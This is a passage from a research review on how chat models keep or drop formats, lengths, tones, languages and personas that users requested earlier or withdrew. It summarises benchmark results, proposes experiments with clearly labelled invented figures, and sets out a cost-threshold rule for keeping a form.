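Varshney and Yadav also gave the untrained Llama a correct list of the rules in force before every user message. The relapse rate was then 14.8%, close to the original 13.0%. When the list also named the withdrawn rules, under the heading "do not follow", the rate rose to 38.0%. They conclude that any prominent mention of a withdrawn rule, even a negative one, makes a model of this size more likely to obey it.

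Zhu's revocation note seems to contradict this. It also names the withdrawn request, yet it reduced relapse from 13.5% to 8.7%.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. The note is a full sentence stating that the user has revoked the request, and it ends with an instruction to follow the latest requirements. The list of withdrawn rules appears next to a similar list of rules to obey, and only the heading distinguishes them. A model that gives the heading too little weight may treat the withdrawn rules as more rules to obey. The list is also repeated before every message, so a withdrawn rule may appear several times, while the note appears once.

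Llama's conversations also contain its earlier replies, so a single relapse can become an example for the next turn, whereas in Zhu's tests the model replies only once. The tasks, languages and models differ too. Zhu used Chinese instructions about named functions with Qwen3-8B, and Varshney and Yadav used formatting rules with Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen might simply handle negative statements better than Llama.

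Wording and repetition seem the most likely causes, but nobody has separated their effects. A researcher could add Zhu's sentence to the formatting conversations, either once or before every message, and add the "do not follow" list to the coding tasks. If the list raised relapse in both settings and the sentence lowered it in both, wording would be the main cause.

One result from Varshney and Yadav counts against a general priming effect. They trained one version of Llama whose own list included withdrawn rules and another whose list omitted them. Relapse was 25.4% in the first and 27.6% in the second, so naming the withdrawn rules did no detectable harm there. But a model that has learned what the withdrawn part of the list means may respond to it differently from a model without that training.

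Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested priming more directly by telling nine open models not to mention a certain word and then measuring its probability. The instruction made the word more likely in most of the models but had little or no such effect in GPT-OSS-20B. Because the comparison prompts left out the whole instruction, including the word, the results can't separate the effect of "do not mention" from the effect of seeing the word at all. They also concern the probability of a single word, so they may not apply to the layout of a whole reply.

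### Old requests that stay visible in revised text

A model can stop following a request but still mention it. Suppose the user asks for a message to their manager about time off, gets bullets, and asks for paragraphs instead. The model might write good paragraphs but open with "Here is the message without bullet points". The user then has to delete that line before sending the message, even though the model hasn't gone back to using bullets.

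*AFVE-Bench* (Chu, 2026) covers a related problem with a text's frame, which is Chu's term for the idea that organises it. In one example, a user asks for a login guide that replaces one method with another. The model describes the new method correctly but begins with "Unlike the earlier persistent-login approach". The benchmark contains 192 such conversations in English and Chinese, and two people independently rated the replies of 11 model configurations.

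When the user asked for text in one frame and then abandoned it for another, 25.5% of replies still showed the old frame. Of the replies that fully adopted the new frame, 19.8% still showed the old one, nearly always as a contrast. The rate ranged from 5.3% for Llama 4 Maverick to 32.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, with GPT-5 at 11.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 23.9%. More capable models did not consistently have lower rates.

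The old frame seems to persist mostly because models tend to explain one idea by contrast with another already mentioned, rather than because a withdrawn request keeps acting. In Chu's baseline conversations, which mention the old frame as an option without the user ever asking for it, that frame still appeared in 19.3% of the replies that adopted the new one. The figure was 20.5% after one earlier request and 19.0% after two, so the request itself made hardly any difference.

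When the old frame appeared in a revised reply, it appeared again in the next one 65.9% of the time, compared with 3.0% when it had been absent. This pattern could come from the model imitating its earlier replies in the conversation, or from topics that invite a comparison every time.

Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, did find an effect of the withdrawal itself. They searched messages and documents that a user meant to send to someone else for statements that the model had removed, excluded or replaced something. In one comparison, such a statement appeared in 35.6% of replies when the user had said at the start to leave an item out, 48.7% when the user said so in the last message, and 64.6% when the user had first asked for the item and then withdrawn the request. Telling the model to leave something out was often enough to produce a comment about it, but asking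 for the item first made a comment more likely.

These tests used recent models, including GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3. Most of the comments came before or after the requested text. After a withdrawal in the chat version of the main test, 56.9% of full replies contained a comment, but only 4.6% had one in the requested text itself.

### How far the small-model results reach

Models with seven or eight billion parameters have the highest relapse rates, and Zhu's two stronger models didn't relapse at all. A leading chatbot of late 2026 would probably follow a clear "no more bullet points" far more reliably than Llama-3.1-8B. But withdrawn content can still affect larger models on harder tasks.

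In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 414 tasks in maths, code, databases and tool use, with the details spread over several messages. In one version, the user proposes a change, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then rejects it, so the right answer stays the same. Across eight models, average accuracy fell from 55.4% without the proposal to 47.4% with it. Over half of this drop may come from the extra conversation, since two harmless clarifications at the same point lowered accuracy to 51.0%.

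The models differed a lot. These are averages over the four kinds of task:

| Model | No interruption | Clarifications | Rejected proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.8% | 45.8% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.5% | 61.4% | 54.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.5% | 54.2% | 58.6% |

A rejected proposal hurt Qwen3-8B's performance most and clearly hurt GPT-5.6 Luna's too. Clarifications hurt Claude Sonnet 5 more than the rejection did, so its small loss after the rejection is weak evidence about the effect of withdrawn content. Across ten models, 59.6% of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected detail, which suggests that models often treated it as still in effect.

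Building on earlier methods such as *MAIGO*, the same researchers trained four open models to answer a full conversation as they would answer a single message containing only the user's final decisions. Average accuracy rose by 10.8 points. Results were less consistent after a rejection, where Qwen3-8B's maths score fell from 37.9% to 23.3%.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also reports substantial drops in performance across several families of models when users revise or redirect a task. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that average scores fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as conversations contained more replaced and withdrawn information. On another set of tasks, keeping an explicit record of the current requirements raised scores from 0.367 to 0.467. This suggests that Zhu's compiled list can also help outside coding,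 though the record only partly solved the problem.

Results are more reassuring for coding agents, which can read and edit a whole software project. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and agent software the same final requirements in different ways. The agents succeeded in 78.8% of attempts when the user stated the requirements once and 80.3% when the user first asked for something and then cancelled it. The success rate was lowest, at 75.8%, when the user just repeated the requirements.

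Individual results were less stable than these averages. In 35 of the 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the plain version, it failed with at least one of four equivalent versions. Agents failed in 19 cases with plain repetition and in 13 with cancellation, so cancellation wasn't especially harmful. Some of these failures are probably random, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on a second attempt at the same prompt. The study used only five underlying tasks, so cancellations could still cause trouble in other tasks.

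None of these studies of stronger models measured whether bulleted lists, French or a pirate persona persisted after the user withdrew the request. A model that confuses two bags with four in a long calculation may still stop using lists when asked. But a model can also copy formatting from its own earlier replies, and Zhu's clean results for stronger models don't cover that.

### How to word a withdrawal

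It is safest for users to describe the format they want now. "Please write in ordinary paragraphs" tells the model what to do, which "stop using bullet points" does not. Zhu's note describing what the code should contain worked better than one that only announced the revocation, although its wording was also stricter. In controlled tests by Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, replies commented on the change 31.8% of the time when a request was replaced and more than half the time when it was withdrawn. In real chats from WildChat, the figures were 5.4% and 36.8%, but the requests users replace may be quite different from those they withdraw.

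Mentioning the old form in one clear sentence seems harmless and may help. A growing list of abandoned rules is riskier, especially in a system message or saved note that the model reads every time. Developers who want a record of withdrawn rules can keep it where the model doesn't see it.

If the old form comes back, the user can restate the current request just before the next question, which also helped in the email experiment. Zhu's useful notes also repeated the current request. When the reply is meant for someone else, asking for only the finished text helps. In the tests by Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, this instruction reduced the rate of comments about the edit from 59.7% to 27.5%. Telling the model that the recipient would see the whole reply reduced it only to 36.4%.

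The user also has to decide how much to withdraw. "No more bullet points" bans bullets for the rest of the chat, including the next time the user wants to compare laptops. "The bullet points were just for the laptops" ends the old request and leaves the model free to choose a format for each new question. Users often mean the second, but none of these experiments tested such a sentence.

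## Measuring carryover of lists, length, tone, language and persona

When a user withdraws a request, any return of the old form is an error and easy to count. A one-off request ends without an announcement, and the model might have used that form anyway. To measure carryover, a researcher therefore needs two sets of replies to the same later message, which must lie outside the request's scope. One set comes from chats where the user made the request earlier, and the other from chats where the user never did. The second set gives the chance rate:

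carryover = share of replies in the requested form after the request − chance rate

If 55% of replies about the bereavement contain bullets when the laptop request came earlier, and 20% do when it didn't, carryover is 35 percentage points. This figure describes the whole set of replies, so we can't use it to tell which ones have bullets because of the request.

A control chat that has the same number of messages as the test chat, and leaves out only the request and the reply in the requested form, is safer than a new chat that contains only the later message. Being in a conversation can change the form of a reply even when nobody has requested a form. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, answers averaged 18 characters when the model got the whole question at once and 86 on the first attempt when it got the question in pieces. *TurnWise*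 (2026) uses a comparison like the new-chat control to test general ability. It compares a model's replies in conversations with its replies to equivalent single messages.

### Lists

A program can detect a list by looking for lines that begin with a bullet or a number, but it needs rules for replies that mix the two. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, counts a reply as bulleted if it has more bulleted lines than numbered ones, and treats bullets under numbered headings as numbered. These rules suit a test in which one instruction is to use bullets and the other is to use numbers. A program that measures carryover should count both kinds of list, since a numbered list is no better than a bulleted one for a grieving user. It should also record how much of the reply is a list, because one short list in a long letter is a milder case than a reply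 made entirely of bullets. The program would still miss short paragraphs that each open with a bold phrase.

Models often use lists without being asked, and some do so more than others. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each model has its own distribution of headers, bold text, bullets and numbered lists, and that ChatGPT's formatting was more elaborate than Claude's at the time. The control replies therefore have to come from the same model as the replies being tested and answer the same questions.

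A high chance rate also limits how much carryover can be measured. If a model uses lists in 90% of its replies to requests for advice, carryover on those questions can't exceed 10 percentage points, however strongly the model imitates its earlier replies. Researchers can avoid this limit by requesting an unusual kind of list, such as one that marks each item with an arrow. Few replies would contain arrows by chance, so nearly every arrow in a later reply would come from the request or from the reply that followed it.

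No one seems to have published a figure for how often one request for bullets leads to bullets in a later, unrelated reply. Varshney and Yadav counted bullets automatically, but the user in their conversations announced every change.

### Length

If a user once asked for two sentences, a later reply of ten sentences could still show carryover, because the model might otherwise have written twenty. A yes-or-no count would miss this, so the researcher can compare the median word counts of replies with and without the earlier request. A median of 150 words with the request and 200 without it would mean that the request had shortened the median reply by 25%.

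Reply length varies so much that a single reply provides almost no evidence of carryover. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) examines real chats in which the assistant's replies centre on about 561 tokens. The average at each point in a chat stays between about 480 and 810 tokens, but individual replies range from almost nothing to well over 2,000. Detecting a 25% change in length would require many replies to the same set of questions.

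Comparing early and late replies within one chat is also unreliable, because length can drift. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, answers to text questions shrank by about a third, from 86 characters on the first attempt to 57 on the tenth. The study also notes that answers in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* grew as the chat went on. Shrinking answers could be mistaken for carryover from a request for brevity, and growing answers could hide such carryover.

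We found no study that measured reply length after a one-off request. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, whose models wrote shorter replies when the conversation history contained one-sentence summaries of earlier replies. Those users hadn't asked for brevity, and imitation is only one possible reason the replies were shorter.

### Tone

Suppose a user asks for one sarcastic product review and then asks about a tax form. Sarcasm in the tax answer would be carryover, but a program can't reliably detect sarcasm, so the researcher needs a person or another model to judge the answer.

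A judge model's reliability depends heavily on what it is shown. In *MultiChallenge*, Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) found that judge models agreed with experienced human raters only 36% of the time when given the whole conversation and asked to assess the last reply. Agreement rose to 93% when the judge saw only the reply and a yes-or-no question written for that test. For the tax answer, the question could be "Is any part of this reply sarcastic?" Hiding the conversation also keeps the judge from knowing which replies followed the request.

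Even a good judge makes errors that shrink the measured effect. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested a judge on replies that deliberately followed or broke an instruction. It recognised 88.3% of those that followed it and wrongly accepted 0.7% of those that broke it. With these error rates, a true difference between two sets of replies shrinks like this:

measured difference = true difference × (0.883 − 0.007)

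A true carryover of 20 points would be measured as about 17.5 points. The underestimate would probably be larger for tone, because Canaverde and colleagues removed instructions that judges often disagreed about, such as "Write a creative response".

The user's own tone also complicates the measurement. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that a chatbot was consistently more positive than the people it talked to but tended to mirror their mood. Someone who asks for a joke may go on writing playfully, so a playful reply could be a response to the latest message rather than to the earlier request. To rule this out, the later message should have the same neutral wording in both sets.

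Carryover of tone is plausible, since the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) reports that chat models follow explicit style instructions but often miss gradual shifts in what a user prefers. The survey doesn't report how often this happens, and there seems to be no study of tone after a one-off request.

### Language

Language is the easiest of the five to measure. If a user asks for a thank-you note in French and then asks in English about tenancy law, a French answer is carryover. Chatbots almost never answer an English question in French unprompted, so five French answers in 100 would be strong evidence of carryover, whereas five extra bulleted replies in 100 could easily be noise.

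*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a program that identifies the language of each line and passes a reply only if every line is in the expected language. The program skips lines of four words or fewer because they are too short to classify reliably. A carryover test would need a looser rule, because an English answer about a French lease might properly quote a French clause. Requiring only most lines to be in the expected language would avoid failing such an answer.

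Their experiment also comes close to isolating the reply route. They gave six models, each with at most 4 billion parameters, four worked examples in one language and then a question that called for an answer in another. Examples in languages with a non-Latin script caused fewer wrong-language replies than examples in Latin script, while similarity between the two languages made no clear difference. When the answer should be in English, French examples might therefore cause more wrong-language replies than Thai ones. But the examples came from a dataset rather than from the model's own replies, and leading chatbots are far larger than the models tested.

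Philippy and colleagues adapted the benchmark from *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024), which covers only single messages and lists changes of language between turns as future work.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) includes conversations, but its instruction to use French appears to apply to the whole conversation. The user kept asking in English for the next chapter of a story, and Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed in French for all eight turns in 78% of conversations. This would be carryover if the user had wanted only one chapter in French. Increasing the model's attention to the instruction raised the share to 84% or 91%, depending on the size of the increase. Each setting had only 32 conversations, so the three percentages represent about 25, 27 and 29 conversations, and the smaller improvement could easily be chance. If the improvement is real,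 the original instruction still affects replies even when the history is full of French.

Carryover of language can be hard to see in chats with real users. *Beyond Bilingual*, a 2026 study of people chatting in four languages, found that they mostly switched languages between messages, and it warns against fixing one language for a whole session. It also cites earlier evidence that users adapt to the chatbot's way of speaking. A user who gets an unwanted French answer may continue in French, and the chat log would then look as if the user had chosen French. A test with scripted messages avoids this problem.

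### Persona

A persona has a voice and an identity, and either can carry over without the other. After explaining tides as a pirate, a model might stop saying "Arr" but still call itself Captain, or give its usual name but keep talking like a pirate. A program can search for a few typical words, but a judge has to assess the rest. As with language, the persona would almost never appear by chance.

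The most useful experiment, reported in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026), began with a fault in the software for "Paul", a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The software put Paul's description in the system prompt when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed, while keeping the earlier conversation in the history. This is equivalent to deleting a request for a persona and keeping the replies that followed it.

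None of 20 sessions failed when the description was present on every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it was absent and the agent had just received one or more automated status checks. In the failures, the agent typically spoke of Paul as someone else or didn't recognise that a user was writing to it. The number of checks made little difference to the failure rate. When the description was absent but the agent had just had a rich conversation in Paul's character, with no automated check in between, it didn't treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions. A conversation can therefore sustain a persona for at least one more reply after the description is removed.

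That last result needs some caution, because a reply can look normal after the identity has changed. In another version, where the user's message didn't mention Paul by name, none of the 10 agents showed an obvious problem, but all 10 identified themselves as Claude when the user then asked who was speaking. A persona test should therefore include a direct question about identity, placed last so that it can't affect the other replies.

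The user wanted the model to stay in character as Paul, so dropping the persona was reversion. Keeping a persona after the role-play had ended would be carryover. The study covers one model and one persona, and it doesn't include a role-play that ends.

In *ANIMASK* (2026), which simulates stories, a model without a character's description at first inferred the character from the story world and earlier scenes, but drifted from that character as the story grew longer. With the description, its portrayal stayed stable throughout. If chats behave the same way, a persona that survives only through old replies would fade rather than grow stronger with each one. No one seems to have directly measured this after a role-play.

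### What multi-turn benchmarks reward

Several benchmarks test instructions over many messages, but most can't detect carryover. Multi-IF (2024) uses three-turn conversations. According to *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), each turn adds requirements that a program can check, such as a format, a length or a required keyword. The score depends on persistence, the share of the requirements in force that the reply obeys.

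A test in which the user only adds requests can't measure carryover, because every earlier request still applies. A model that judges perfectly how long each request applies would get the same score as one that never stops following a request. A developer who trained a model to do well on such a test would reward persistence without discouraging carryover.

MultiChallenge has the same limitation in its instruction-retention category, which makes up 69 of its 273 tests. In each, the user's first message says that an instruction applies to the whole conversation, and nothing later contradicts it. For example, an organiser of a children's film festival rules out films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18, and the model must still respect this several messages later. Of the six leading models the researchers first tested, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging 41.4% across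 all four categories. The score is low partly because the researchers deliberately kept only tests that at least three of those six models failed.

Han (2025), in *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?*, presents MultiTurnInstruct, a set of about 1,100 conversations covering nine tasks. Most of the tasks reward remembering, such as keeping a secret, respecting a diet or returning to an earlier task. In one task, the user asks a different question about the same products in each round, so answering the old question is an error. This penalises outdated content but not outdated style, because the score depends only on whether the answer is correct. A chatbot that gave every answer in the persona of a pirate would lose no points, as long as the scoring program could still find the right product.

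Han also found the opposite weakness in an older benchmark, MT-Bench, where removing the earlier messages did not lower the score. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 7.94 out of 10 both with the full conversation and with only the latest message.

SEQUOR comes closer to ordinary requests about form. Canaverde and colleagues collected 1,446 instructions from real chats, such as "All responses must be snarky", and built 1,400 conversations of 50 turns. To exclude instructions that models tend to follow by default, they kept only those that at least 70% of ordinary replies broke, so a reply would follow an instruction by chance at most about 30% of the time. They tested ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the last.

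| Design | What the user does | Average fall | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Gives one instruction at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Tuples | Gives three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Add | Adds one every 5 or 10 turns, up to three | 63% | 40% |
| Replace | Replaces the instruction every 5 or 10 turns | Accuracy recovers at each replacement | Up to 12% |
| Everything | Adds or replaces instructions at random | 27% | 9% |

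In the last design, only Gemini and Qwen3-235B stayed above 70% accuracy throughout, and most of the others were below 60% by the end. The models tested were mostly open or low-cost, so the scores are weak evidence about the leading chatbots of late 2026.

In the replacement design, the judge checks only the instruction now in force, so carryover from the old instruction lowers the score only if it breaks the new one. If the user replaces "be snarky" with "don't use any pronouns", a snarky reply without pronouns gets full marks. Chu points out that in multi-turn benchmarks more generally, a reply can meet the current request and still show traces of the one it replaced.

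Some benchmarks reward models for carrying something forward without being asked. *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) treats the time period of a first question as applying to later ones until the user changes it. This rule makes sense for facts because people rarely repeat the year in every question, but it would work poorly for bullet-point formatting.

### Two tests that include lapsed requests

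No benchmark has turned up that penalizes a model for still following a one-off request about form after the user changes the subject. The closest is EvolIF, which Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) present in *One Battle After Another*. It is built from 541 topics and 12 groups of requirements, and each of its 150 conversations keeps a separate list of requirements for every topic. At each turn, the scripted user can continue a topic, start a new one or return to an old one. When the topic changes, the previous topic's requirements stop applying without the user withdrawing them, which is how many one-off requests end.

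A conversation continues until the model has failed three times in a row. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and met all the scored requirements in 14.1 of them, while Llama 4 Maverick did so in only 3.9. But the score again counts only the requirements of the current topic. Requirements in the same group are mutually exclusive, so an old one can cause a failure if it conflicts with a new one, as capitals would with lower case. If the new topic has no rule about capitals, the score doesn't penalize a reply written entirely in capitals.

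Turning EvolIF into a test of carryover might not take much work, because Jia and colleagues' software already records the requirements of each topic. A researcher could also check each reply against the previous topic's requirements, then subtract the rate at which replies meet them by chance. They could do this with saved conversations. It would be harder to make sure that the original wording limited each requirement to its topic.

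*TellOnce* (2026) does label how long instructions should last. It describes a system that stores users' corrections for coding agents and tests it on 192 instructions, of which 120 should persist, 48 apply to one task, and 24 describe a lasting rule without making clear when it applies. The system stored 113 of the 120 and made none of the other 72 persistent. The test catches both forgetting and excessive persistence, since a system that stored nothing would make no errors on the 72 but would miss all 120. However, it measures only what the system stores, and an unstored request can still affect later replies while it remains in the conversation history.

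### A crossed test of the two routes

Even a reliable carryover figure wouldn't show whether the request or the formatted reply was responsible. To separate them, a researcher can vary both in the same experiment. The first message asks for the laptop comparison with or without "in bullet points", and the assistant's comparison is in bullets or in prose with the same facts. This gives four histories. Each ends with the same message about the father, and the researcher counts how many of the new replies contain bullets. These figures are invented:

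| First message | Comparison in prose | Comparison in bullets |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | 20% | 45% |
| "In bullet points" | 28% | 55% |

The 20% is the chance rate, and the two effects follow by subtraction:

request effect = 28 − 20 = 8 points

reply effect = 45 − 20 = 25 points

If the effects were additive, the last history would give 20 + 8 + 25 = 53%. The actual figure is 55%, so the interaction adds 2 points. The request (8 points), the bulleted reply (25) and the interaction (2) make up the full 35 points of carryover. In this example, the bulleted reply matters about three times as much as the request, so a developer would do better to remove the reply's formatting than to work on the model's judgement of scope.

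The interaction is the least reliable of the three estimates. With 200 independent replies to each history, the 95% margin of error would be about ±8 points for the request effect, ±9 for the reply effect and ±13 for the interaction. The reply effect would be clear, the request effect borderline, and the interaction indistinguishable from zero. Narrowing the interaction's margin to ±2 points would take more than 8,000 replies per history. The researcher should also spread the replies over many questions, because replies to a single question would show only how the model treats that question.

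The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. The request alone multiplies the odds of bullets by 1.56, and the bulleted reply alone multiplies them by 3.27. Multiplying the starting odds by both predicts bullets in 56% of replies, slightly more than the actual 55%, whereas adding the two effects in percentage points predicts less than 55%. Researchers shouldn't draw strong conclusions from an interaction this small.

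When the history contains a request and a prose reply, the model may also continue the pattern of ignoring the user, which would make the figure of 8 points too low. A researcher could check this by replacing the comparison with "Acknowledged", as Li and colleagues did, in chats with and without the request. That reply neither follows nor breaks the request. The user's first message should also have the same length in every version. For example, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) matches a request for a concise reply with a neutral sentence that differs in length by at most one token.

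### Catching a model that forgets everything

A model could get a perfect result on this test by ignoring the conversation. If it used bullets in 20% of replies whatever the history, every effect would be zero. But it would also fail to follow a user's request to use bullets permanently.

Two more histories prevent this. In one the user writes "always use bullet points", and in the other "for this answer only, use bullet points". Both contain the bulleted comparison, and both end with the message about the father. The first tests whether the model keeps a standing instruction, and the second whether it drops a request with a clear limit. The figures are again invented:

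| Model | "For this answer only" | "In bullet points" | "Always" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the example | 48% | 55% | 90% |
| One that forgets everything | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One that keeps every form | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| One that judges scope well | 21% | 23% | 95% |

The difference between the first and last columns shows how well each model adjusts to the stated scope. It is 42 points for the model in the example, 74 for the one that judges scope well, and zero for the other two. It shouldn't replace the separate error rates, because a model could score well on it and still use unwanted bullets in half its replies.

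The first row also shows how much the wording helps. With the bulleted comparison in the history, the plain request raises the rate from 45% to 55%. Adding "for this answer only" to the request lowers the rate to 48%, removing 7 of those 10 points. The 25 points from the bulleted reply remain because the added words limit the request but don't change the reply that follows it.

Explicit words such as "always" make the task easier than it usually is, so the researcher should also end the plain "in bullet points" history with "and the tablet?". Bullets are correct there, although the user never said how long the request would last. *PairPref* (2026) uses a similar pairing for saved preferences, keeping the preference and the request the same and changing only the situation, so that the preference should guide one reply and not the other. A model that used bullets for the tablet and its ordinary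 style for the bereavement would have inferred the request's scope from the conversation.

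## When carryover helps the user and when it harms

A model can rarely be sure which replies a request is meant to cover, so it risks either keeping a form the user no longer wants or dropping one they still expect. Sometimes carryover does no harm because the form suits the next reply regardless of what the user meant. For example, if the laptop user next asks what to pack for a week in Norway, they would probably want a bulleted list even though their original request didn't cover that question.

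### What users gain when a form stays

Keeping the same format helps most when the replies belong together. Suppose someone selling twenty used books asks for the first listing as three short lines, giving the title, condition and price, then sends only notes for the other nineteen. Buyers can compare the books more easily if all the listings look alike, and the seller has to fix any that don't.

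Carryover can help a language learner who asks for replies in French and later writes in English to ask what "quand même" means. They may well want the explanation in French, since the point is to practice reading French. If the model switches to English whenever they do, they have to ask for French again after every such question.

That repetition is tiresome. *RecalibrateGPT* (2026) includes a survey of 12 people who used chatbots at least five days a week. They gave 96 examples of prompts they had needed to resend, and one recurring complaint was "retyping fatigue". One said, "I kept retyping the same constraints because the answer drifted". A survey of 12 heavy users can't show how common the problem is, and their constraints may have concerned content as much as form.

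### Conceptual pacts

Conversations between people give some idea of what users might expect. The psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996) studied how speakers choose names for things. People in separate conversations chose the same term for a common object only about 10% of the time, but partners within a conversation soon settled on one.

In Brennan and Clark's experiments, one person described pictures so that a partner could put a matching set of cards in order. Some sets contained several shoes, so the pair needed a narrower name such as "loafer". Later sets contained only one shoe, so "shoe" would have been enough. Speakers often kept saying "loafer", especially if they had already used it several times. With a new partner, they were more likely to go back to the simpler word. Brennan and Clark concluded that the original pair had formed a conceptual pact. *Private Etymology*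 (2026), a paper on symbols shared by people and AI systems, describes such a pact as a temporary and revisable agreement about how to describe an object.

A user who asks for bullets and gets them might feel that they and the chatbot have agreed to use them. The user would then expect the bullets to continue for a while, even after the original reason for them had gone, but would expect a new chat to start without them.

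The comparison with naming pacts is limited. An over-precise name such as "loafer" does the listener almost no harm because it still identifies the right shoe, but a list can be the wrong way to answer a grieving person. Speakers also abandon a pact when it stops working. And the model's carryover may not reflect any agreement. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), AI agents succeeded at a similar game, describing abstract shapes to each other, without forming pacts tied to a particular partner.

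### What the wrong form costs

A list tends to leave out the words that connect one point to the next. That hardly matters when the points are battery life and weight, but someone whose father has just died may need to hear why it is all right to tell their manager very little, and a list of six separate instructions doesn't explain that. In *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of how people perceive empathy in chatbots, one participant wanted the agent to "adapt its answers and formatting" to the emotion they were sharing. This is only one remark, but it suggests that some users see formatting as part of the response to their feelings.

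Brevity can be dangerous when it carries over. Suppose a user asks for one-line answers during a quiz and later asks how much paracetamol they can take for a headache. A one-line answer could give the daily maximum but might leave out the warning that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol. A joking tone can also do harm. A user who enjoyed a pirate's explanation of tides won't want a letter from the cancer clinic explained in the same voice.

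Sometimes carryover harms someone outside the chat. The French learner might ask for a note telling the babysitter what to do if their child has an allergic reaction. If the chatbot writes it in French and the babysitter reads only English, the learner may not notice the problem, because they can read the note themselves.

Users may also not realize that a change in the replies comes from something they wrote earlier. The person who wanted two-sentence answers while changing trains might get two sentences on a complicated question the next evening. If they have forgotten the request, they won't know to withdraw it and might conclude that the chatbot has nothing more to tell them.

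### How users react

Users regularly complain about form in chat logs, though other complaints are much more common. In *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), human annotators recorded the reasons for users' dissatisfaction in a sample of 50 real ChatGPT conversations. Style mismatches, such as bullets instead of paragraphs or a long answer instead of a short one, made up 7.0% of those reasons. Half of the reasons were requests to revise the reply, and some of those could also have been about form. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of ChatGPT logs, one student told ChatGPT to "re-answer my question in paragraph form and in simpler terms". These figures don't separate complaints about carryover from complaints about a model's ordinary habits.

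Users may complain about form more often in speech, where they can't skim. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports that 42.8% of user comments on audio models mentioned a robotic or unnatural speaking style and 17.2% mentioned replies that were too long.

In *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), 94.1% of participants said they usually correct a chatbot by sending a follow-up message, 70.6% by copying and changing an earlier prompt, and 23.5% by restarting the conversation. Only 5.9% said they didn't correct earlier inputs. The percentages all match whole numbers out of 17, so the group was probably small.

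Those answers describe what people do when they decide to correct something, and they may not do that often. Shi and colleagues found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in only about 12.8% of conversations with more than one exchange. That is probably an undercount, because their model missed about half of the dissatisfaction that human annotators found.

Interviews with 16 chatbot users in *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) help explain why users may not tell a chatbot what is wrong with a reply. Many just sent the prompt again, and others started a new chat or tried another chatbot. Under time pressure, some accepted a worse reply and fixed it by hand. Several inexperienced users hadn't known they could give feedback. Others knew something was wrong but couldn't put it into words, which seems especially likely with tone.

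### A threshold for keeping or dropping a form

These costs can go into a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the user meant the request to cover the next reply. Let D be the cost of wrongly dropping the form, and C the cost of wrongly keeping it. The expected cost of each choice is the cost of the error multiplied by its probability:

expected cost of keeping = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of dropping = p × D

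Keeping the form is better when (1 − p)C is less than pD, which rearranges to:

p > C ÷ (C + D)

The threshold for keeping the form depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If wrongly dropping the form is three times as bad as wrongly keeping it, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. If wrongly keeping it is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), derived a more general version of this rule for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and decided whether to open their calendar. He gave a value to each of four outcomes, according to whether the program acted and whether the user wanted it to. In his terms, D is how much better acting is than doing nothing when the user wants the action, and C is how much better doing nothing is than acting when they don't. The rule depends only on these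 two differences, so the two correct choices don't have to be equally valuable.

Here is the rule applied to four messages, with invented probabilities and costs:

| Next message | p | C to D | Threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And the tablet?" after bulleted laptops | 90% | 1 to 3 | 25% | Keep bullets |
| A question in English from the French learner | 60% | 1 to 2 | 33% | Keep French |
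| How to justify the laptop's price to a partner | 55% | 1 to 1 | 50% | Keep bullets, narrowly |
| The father's death | 5% | 3 to 1 | 75% | Drop bullets |

In both versions of the laptop conversation, the model can decide just by comparing the harm of wrongly keeping the bullets with the harm of wrongly dropping them. Even if it could not tell what the user meant and put p at 50%, it would keep them for the tablet and drop them for the bereavement. It needs a good estimate of p only when the two mistakes are about equally harmful, as in the question about the partner. OpenAI's presumption that earlier context still applies works like a threshold below 50%, which suits a follow-up about laptops better than a message about a death.

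Dropping every form produced the fewest errors in the earlier example of 70 one-off requests and 30 standing instructions, but it can still do more harm than keeping every form. If each wrongly dropped form does three units of harm and each wrongly kept form does one, dropping everything does 90 units of harm and keeping everything does 70.

### Costs that vary and errors that nobody reports

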